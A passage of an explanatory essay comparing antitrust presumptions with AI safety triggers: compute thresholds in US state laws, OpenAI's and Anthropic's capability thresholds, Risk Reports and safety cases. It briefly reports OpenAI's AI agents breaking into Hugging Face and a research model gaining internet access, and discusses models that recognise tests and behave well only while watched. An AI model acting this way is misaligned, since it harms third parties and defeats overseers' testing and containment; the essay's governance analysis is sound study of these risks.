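The Supreme Court has not reconsidered the presumption because no suitable case reaches it. Companies usually abandon a merger once a judge has provisionally blocked it, and others settle, as in the Paramount case. Wright estimates that a deal would have to wait at least four years for a Supreme Court decision. In Truth on the Market's *How a Bad Presumption Became Too Useful to Kill*, the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that also opposes the presumption, explains its survival using public choice theory, which looks at the incentives of officials. An agency has good reason to keep a tool that helps it win cases, but it would have the same reason if the tool were accurate, so this explanation doesn't show that the presumption is wrong. Many of these critics also share the view of Frank Easterbrook, a judge and Chicago scholar,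 that wrongly forbidding useful conduct does more harm than wrongly allowing harmful conduct.

### Europe's turn towards effects

European courts moved towards judging conduct by its effects in a case about discounts. In 2009 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined the chip maker Intel 1.06 billion euros, largely for giving computer manufacturers rebates if they bought all or nearly all their processors from it. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2014 because it considered such rebates from a dominant company harmful by their nature. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set that judgment aside in 2017. It ruled that if a company brings evidence that its rebates could not exclude competitors, the Commission must examine how much of the market they covered, how long they lasted, how large they were and whether they could shut out a competitor as efficient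 as the dominant company.

The last of these questions can be answered with arithmetic. Suppose a manufacturer needs 100 chips, which the dominant company sells for 100 dollars each, or 10 per cent less if the manufacturer buys all of them from it. Buying all 100 there costs 9,000 dollars. If the manufacturer buys 20 from a competitor instead, it loses the discount and pays 8,000 dollars for the other 80. To match the offer, the competitor can therefore charge at most 1,000 dollars for its 20 chips, or 50 dollars each. An equally efficient competitor can do that if a chip costs 40 dollars to make, but the same discount shuts it out if a chip costs 60.

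In 2022 the General Court annulled the fine because it found errors in the Commission's analysis of these effects, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024. The Intel judgments kept the presumption against such rebates but allowed a company to challenge it with evidence. The Commission's final defeat, fifteen years after it imposed the fine, also showed how hard the effects can be to prove.

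Merger policy has now moved in a similar direction. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, replacing those of 2004 and 2008. The new guidelines give detailed guidance on efficiencies, including gains from innovation and investment that may take longer to appear. They will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027.

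Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* explains how the Commission planned to weigh these gains in its April 2026 draft. Companies would present a "theory of benefit", an account of how the merger would lower prices or improve products. The Commission would consider it together with its own theory of harm, instead of treating efficiencies as a defence. The companies would have to show that the benefits were verifiable, depended on the merger and would reach consumers. The Commission also warned in the draft that the more market power a merger creates, the less likely a given cost saving is to protect customers.

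Wolters Kluwer's contributors welcomed the change but thought the draft still favoured evidence of harm. For example, companies would have to quantify their benefits where reasonably possible, but the Commission would not have to quantify the harm. The Commission said it placed the burden on the companies because they usually hold the relevant facts. The contributors replied that this is equally true of the facts about harm. Network Law Review's *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* went further and argued that a policy that considers only lost rivalry will make systematic errors of its own.

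According to the law firm White & Case, in *The European Commission's new draft Merger Guidelines*, the draft kept structural evidence, including market definition, market shares and the HHI, within a more flexible framework. The new approach to efficiencies can change the outcome of only a few deals. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission approved more than 99 per cent of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years and cleared 95 per cent without conditions. Evidence of benefits is most likely to matter in the other 5 per cent, where the Commission demanded changes or refused approval.

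## The case for fixed triggers for AI models

A high market share can lead a court to stop a merger. The numerical thresholds in American state AI laws have milder consequences. A developer that passes them must publish documents, report serious incidents or hire an auditor. AI companies have separately set capability thresholds for their own models, and crossing one can delay a release. Supporters of fixed triggers often want to combine the two kinds of threshold, using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide what the developer must do.

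### Computing and revenue in American law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust a trained model using further examples or rewards. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the law would not cover it. The law would cover it if the developer doubled the training data, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, or kept the original data and added 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

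Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

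New York and Illinois have copied both numbers. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a national version, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

| Law | Training compute | Size of developer | Main duties |
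|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Any | Publish a basic report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| | | Revenue over $500 million in a year | Publish a risk framework and comply with it; summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Any | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| | | Revenue over $500 million in a year | As in California, and file a disclosure statement |
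| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million in a year | As in New York, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Over 10²⁶ | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| | | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
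| | | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

None of these lines bans a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest. It forbids large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only has to give details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and no official has to approve the model.

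The Illinois auditor also checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and does not judge the model. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the findings. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having outside assessors judge the largest developers' safeguards and recommend corrections. Its power to suspend a model depends on a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and no number can establish that such a risk exists.

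The revenue tests single out companies that can afford the duties, but revenue has little to do with danger. A model from a company with 300 million dollars of revenue is no safer than the same model from a larger one. Lawmakers settled the California figure partly by bargaining. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they answered opponents with changes that included raising the revenue test from 100 million dollars to 500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

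Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company is building. A laboratory that earned 60 million dollars over three years and spent 3 billion on AI would escape California's heavier duties but count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to investment would spare start-ups. However, the bill requires a developer to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory with no revenue would escape the upper tiers however much it spent.

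### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is usually the "if" half of an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and it delays its work until it does. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has encouraged companies to adopt it. Making the commitment conditional helps people with different expectations about AI to agree, because someone who doubts that any model will soon help a novice build a weapon gives up little by promising safeguards in case one does.

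OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model can "find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them" if it has suitable tools and access. It can do this against many well-defended targets without a person directing each stage.

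Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One, set in 2025, covers a model that could significantly help a person with few resources follow scientific protocols, and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Testers can test for OpenAI's threshold by giving the model a practice network to attack. Because Google DeepMind's threshold describes a change in what a person can do, testers also have to find out how well similar people do without the model.

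The state laws give such commitments some legal force. They require a large developer's framework to describe the capability thresholds it uses and the safeguards it applies as a result. In New York, a developer that does not follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the framework said that a model would not be released until its safeguards were ready, releasing it early would break the law. But the developer writes the thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic has done with its own policy, if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

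A company may also make a promise in a document that the law does not cover. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Unlike the older Preparedness Framework, it relies on the legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework can therefore apply to models that no compute-based law covers, but courts may be unable to enforce promises that appear only there.

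### What a line set in advance can do

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so they know early whether a law with a compute threshold will apply to them. They cannot apply capability thresholds as early. California's lawmakers valued early notice. Under AGORA's text of the state's law, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must aim for simple tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

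Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accept critics' claim that any particular compute threshold is arbitrary, but point out that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is just as arbitrary. They think most developers will know whether they are above or below a threshold, because training runs often differ in compute by a factor of ten or more. They also consider compute use hard to disguise, although a developer can train a smaller model to imitate a large one and get similar performance with much less compute.

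A compute threshold also reduces the amount of testing needed. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups. If companies released 1,000 models in a year and a full set of tests cost a million dollars per model, testing them all would cost a billion dollars. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that analysts expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027. Testing only those would cost 30 million dollars, and the developers of the other 970 would pay nothing for testing.

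The saving is worthwhile only if few of those 970 models are dangerous. Transformer argues that new dangers are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which have consistently been the most capable. This supports using a compute threshold to catch the first model with a given dangerous ability. It doesn't cover later models that acquire the same ability with less compute, a problem the article deliberately leaves aside. The article also rejects compute as the sole ground for stopping a release and would base that decision on test results.

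A different advantage of capability thresholds is that a company adopts them before it knows what they will cost. Once the model is finished, the company has paid for the training and loses sales with every week of delay, and its staff may be inclined to read ambiguous test results in the model's favour. A threshold written a year earlier makes this harder, because the company must either apply it or openly change it.

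OpenAI's treatment of Astra offers some support for fixed triggers. The company announced that its own model had crossed the Critical line and therefore required stronger safeguards. These are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, as Astra approached the threshold and after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The revision could make the rules stricter, but a company can reopen a voluntary threshold just when it is about to become costly. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

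Outsiders can often tell when a developer has crossed a compute threshold. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Someone who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can check the developer's figure, unless the chips were also working on other models. With a capability threshold, outsiders depend on the developer to let them test the model or to publish honest results. Anyone can test the model once it is on sale, but the developer has already decided to release it by then.

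Shared triggers can also make it easier for competitors to be careful. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to the others. OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. It did not say where the first threshold should be.

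OpenAI suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help show when a model had reached a threshold. Perplexity reflects the result of training, so it is closer to capability than compute is, but it does not show whether a model can do something specific, such as plan a cyberattack. The argument about competitors supports thresholds that a law or an agreement sets for everyone, but it gives little support to the present company frameworks, in which each company chooses its own.

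### Starting from a tolerable risk

Companies need a reason for where they set a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose starting from the amount of risk society will tolerate, as other industries do. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

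For AI, a regulator or company would first decide what probability of a given harm is acceptable. Analysts would then trace how a model could lead to that harm, and estimate the capability at which the risk becomes too high and the safeguards that would make it acceptable again. The resulting if-then commitment would require those safeguards if a model reached that capability.

Suppose society will accept at most one extra mass-casualty attack in 1,000 years, and that 50 novices a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. If the model raises each novice's chance of success by p, it adds 50p attacks a year. To keep this at or below 0.001, p can be at most 2 in 100,000. If safeguards stop the model from helping 99 of every 100 novices, it adds 0.5p attacks a year, so p can be as high as 2 in 1,000. If p is between these two limits, the model is acceptable only with the safeguards.

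The inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many people make the attempt each year, and if the number were 500 instead of 50, both limits would fall by a factor of ten. A trial with a few hundred novices also could not detect an improvement of 2 in 100,000. Testers would have to measure something easier, such as whether novices can complete one laboratory step, and then guess how much that step matters.

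Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide cases, and warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They recommend using a tolerable level of risk to help choose the capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. Setting that level helps even when the estimates are rough, because a company that has already stated how much risk is acceptable cannot so easily adjust its view to suit a finished model.

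In the US, SB 53, the laws that followed it and the FRONTIER Act all specify how severe a catastrophe must be, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability for one. They leave large developers to choose their own capability thresholds. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would require a judgement on whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, with no fixed limit on the risk. OpenAI's promise to minimise risks "sufficiently" contains no figure either. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to set such a figure.

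### Which trigger is structural

In antitrust, "structural" refers to the number and size of the sellers in a market. A firm's market share depends on its competitors, and it falls if they double their sales while the firm's own sales stay the same. Training compute, by contrast, is an input to a single model, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is above the threshold no matter how many similar models exist.

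The closest equivalent to compute in merger law is the size of a deal, which helps determine whether the companies must notify the agencies. Hovenkamp and Shapiro objected to presuming harm from size alone. Their objection doesn't apply to the American compute thresholds, which impose duties without presuming harm, but the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

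A capability is more directly linked to harm than compute or market share is. A long training run can produce a mediocre model, and a merged firm with a large share may still face new competitors. A model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without guidance already has much of what a cyberattack requires, although someone must still obtain access and get past the safeguards. Capability thresholds therefore resemble a cut-off for pricing pressure, which also applies a fixed number to evidence about likely effects. They resemble the presumption against mergers in one respect, because a model that crosses the threshold is delayed until the developer has dealt with the danger.

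Of the three measures, only market share is structural. A structural trigger for AI would have to measure a model's surroundings, such as how many people can use it, how easily they could get the same help elsewhere, and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. The definitions of catastrophic risk in the American laws include the second of these factors, because they exclude information that is already publicly available from sources other than AI models. The compute threshold includes none of them. A developer can make a model much more dangerous by publishing its parameters, without changing its training compute or its capabilities. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly accounts for this by listing the release of parameters among the changes that can require a new report on the model.

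## The case for assessing each AI model on its own

### Capability is only part of the danger

A model can become more dangerous without gaining any new ability, so supporters of case-by-case assessment also want to weigh its safeguards, its users, how they access it and what help they could find elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written much of this approach into its safety policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

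In the earlier example, 50 novices a year try to make a biological weapon, and society will accept at most one extra attack in 1,000 years. Model A would raise each novice's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, but its developer keeps it on its own servers and stops it from helping 99 of every 100 novices. It adds 50 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0005 attacks a year, half the limit. Model B raises the chance by only 1 in 10,000, but its developer has published the parameters, so anyone can remove the safeguards. It adds 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 attacks a year, five times the limit. A capability threshold set between the two would restrict A, which is within the limit, and allow B, which exceeds it.

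A more detailed rule could deal with this pair by setting a lower threshold for models with published parameters. It would also need to account for the strength of the filters and the kinds of user, which can change after the lawmaker has written the rule. If someone found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, and half the novices used it, Model A would add 0.025 attacks a year. An assessor can revise the judgement once the jailbreak is known, but under a threshold based on capability the model's classification would stay the same.

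Help that people could get elsewhere is harder to account for. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models and a novice could use any of them. Withdrawing one would prevent almost no attacks, so each company could truthfully report that its model's marginal risk is very low, even though the five models together cause all of the risk. Someone who assesses models one at a time also has to estimate the total risk, or they will approve all five.

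### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy was built on AI Safety Levels, which paired each level of capability with the safeguards it would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and release.

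This pause allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations every three months and show a sixfold margin of scaling between the model it tested and a dangerous one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under these rules and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their methods. In one field, the tests were not designed to show the sixfold margin, and the company had no way to measure such a margin with confidence.

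Version 2.0, published the same month, moved a long way towards assessment. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that preset tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too soon. Anthropic also no longer thought that one of its triggers, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, called for stronger safeguards at the level it had first chosen. Reaching that level would no longer require them automatically, but the company would test the model further and speed up its preparation of them.

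The thresholds became harder to apply as the models improved. One covered any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

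### Version 3.0 and the Risk Reports

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company removed language that implied a pause and stopped listing the safeguards that future safety levels would require, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It kept its existing safeguards, including the third-level protections it had activated for its stronger models.

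The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, the old policy promised security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model's parameters once models became sufficiently capable. Williams and Freund point out that this standard now appears only among the recommendations. The duty to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely also appears only there, although Anthropic expects to meet that standard for some of its thresholds.

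Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, then estimates the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

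The chief executive and another senior officer approve each report. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's total risk is high but relies heavily on its own small marginal risk to justify going ahead, it also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors. Anthropic also has to disclose the total risk, and these two requirements partly address the problem of the five companies.

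*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's account of the second report, describes a problem that a capability threshold would not have caught. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, and its risk rating for that threat worsened, although it remained no higher than "low". The models' capabilities had not caused this change. But Anthropic had failed to notice the gap earlier, and an assessment that relies on a broken safeguard is wrong until someone discovers the failure.

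### The thresholds that remain

Anthropic did not abandon thresholds. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has four:

| Threshold | What reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones |
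| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A heavily used model with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports |
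| Automated research and development | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Research stronger security; log and analyse internal development; test for hidden goals; publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |

Except for the weapons safeguards, most of Anthropic's own plans consist of research, monitoring and reporting. The company promises no automatic delay, but it would delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated research threshold. If it clearly led its competitors, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. If all the competitors with such models had made strong arguments of their own, it would wait until its safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

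The automated research threshold therefore still matters a great deal, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing, used three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would bring two ninefold gains in one year, for a total gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

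Another question led to the July revision, which was whether AI tools would cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without the tools, and they restored it to ninefold, they would have doubled the rate without making it faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might just continue at its old pace. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

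In November the company announced that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the pace of progress across the company's research can double without this showing up in any one model.

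The evaluator METR, which had examined Anthropic's earlier data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the line. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line. Nobody would expect a company at 1.97 to be noticeably safer than one at 2, and estimates this uncertain can't reliably distinguish the two.

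### Which reasons favour assessment

Anthropic's main reason for its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a collective-action problem, in which companies would all gain from acting together but each would be worse off acting alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe.

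This reasoning does not favour case-by-case assessment over thresholds. If Anthropic had stopped because of a thorough assessment, its competitors would still have continued. Like OpenAI's argument for shared thresholds, the reasoning supports rules that bind every developer, and those rules could be fixed triggers. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

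Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper set out the idea of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. He and Anthropic also objected to how the thresholds worked in practice. Crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The more ambiguous the threshold, the easier it was to avoid saying so. Karnofsky stressed how much effort the third-level safeguards had taken and thought the strictest security standards were not yet achievable.

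Much of this incentive comes from what follows from a finding, so it would remain if the method of assessment changed. If a finding of high risk led to a pause, staff writing a Risk Report would have the same reason to find that the risk was low. Version 3.0 weakens the incentive mainly because an unfavourable report no longer commits the company to stopping.

Assessing each model does help in one respect, because it can reduce a company's temptation to understate risk. If crossing a threshold obliges a company to spend $200 million on security, a tiny difference in a test score can decide whether it spends all of that or nothing, so the temptation is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous. If the required spending rose gradually with the estimated risk, understating the risk slightly would save little money. This advantage disappears when the decision is whether to release the model, because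 that has to be yes or no.

The argument that thresholds measure danger badly is the only one that supports case-by-case assessment itself. Anthropic could not show its sixfold margin, had set one trigger too low, and has repeatedly rewritten the definition of automated research. An assessor who is not tied to a single test can replace a test that stops working and use other kinds of evidence.

But the assessor also needs good measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. When tests no longer distinguish between models, a developer that assesses each model has to rely more on its own staff's opinions.

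METR (2026) found this weakness in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

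### Broken promises and self-reporting

Some critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let people go on believing the pause was binding. Readers who knew about the exception had less reason to feel misled, but they could still ask why they should trust the new commitments when the same company now decides which risks are acceptable.

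At first, Williams and Freund worried mainly about the loss of the pause. A company that breaks a public promise by releasing a dangerous model can expect a scandal. They doubted that a long report conceding the danger and defending the release would cause one. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

They also object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested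 a review of the August report and recommended that it do so next time. He also thought it odd that Anthropic had not counted cyberattacks among the main threats, and complained that it sometimes conceded his objections without changing its conclusions.

Outside reviewers can correct mistakes, as METR did with the survey, but the public may still be unable to check their work. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. With a compute threshold, an outsider who can count chips can at least check the main number.

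Despite these objections, Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had to argue that its models added little to the risk from competitors, whether or not this was true. They also valued the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, for example by requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability level.

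Anthropic did hold back later in the year, though no public promise required it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that it also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow it down. His decision weakens the fear that a company without a pause commitment will never pause. But the company chose when to stop and for how long, and nobody outside it could have insisted on a pause.

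### How a safety case works

If a developer judges its own models, others need a way to find the weak points in its reasoning. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this. A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated use, for example that a company's staff can work with a certain model at low risk of serious sabotage. The developer then argues for the claim by breaking it into smaller ones that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. Finally, reviewers try to defeat the case by looking for false evidence and for facts that would make true evidence irrelevant.

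The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment follows this pattern. One of its smaller claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train bad behaviour, a study of the training methods it used, and tests of how the finished models behave.

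Suppose 100 of every 1,000 such models have a hidden fault. If behavioural tests catch 80 of these and raise no false alarms, 920 models pass, of which 20, or about 2 per cent, are faulty. Now suppose a reviewer finds that faulty models can often detect when they are being tested and behave well until the test is over. If the tests therefore catch only 20 faulty models, 980 models pass, of which 80, or about 8 per cent, are faulty. The results still accurately record how each model behaved during the test, but they are much weaker evidence for the claim.

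Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report. It also claims that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if a model had such a fault. A reviewer should ask whether the tests and the safeguards could fail for the same reason, since a model that recognises a test might also recognise when its developer is monitoring it. If the developer cannot answer, it can add a safeguard, hold the model back, or make a narrower claim, such as one that covers only use by a few supervised staff.

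This process makes disagreements easier to locate, because a critic can point to the step that fails. But it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thought it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

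OpenAI had an immediate reason to examine training, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new arrangements, which include safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before release.

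Each stage raises different questions. During research, the main concern is containment. OpenAI therefore now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the barriers, and can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before staff can use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and it monitors the model closely afterwards. Because many more people could misuse a model after release, it could pass the review for internal use but fail the one for release, which a single verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" would not allow.

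OpenAI has kept its capability thresholds alongside these reviews. It used a fixed threshold to decide that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but someone then had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough. Anthropic has proposed combining the two methods in law as well. Its legislative proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and use revenue and spending thresholds to identify the very large developers. Those developers would have to test their models, show how they had reduced the risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results.

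## Presumptions that a company can rebut

A rebuttable presumption also combines a fixed line with judgement, but crossing the line gives only a provisional answer. It can work almost like a fixed rule or almost like an open inquiry, depending on how much proof the company needs, what it may contest and when it must do so. American courts worked out many of these details for mergers in a dispute over mining equipment.

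### Drilling rigs and the three steps

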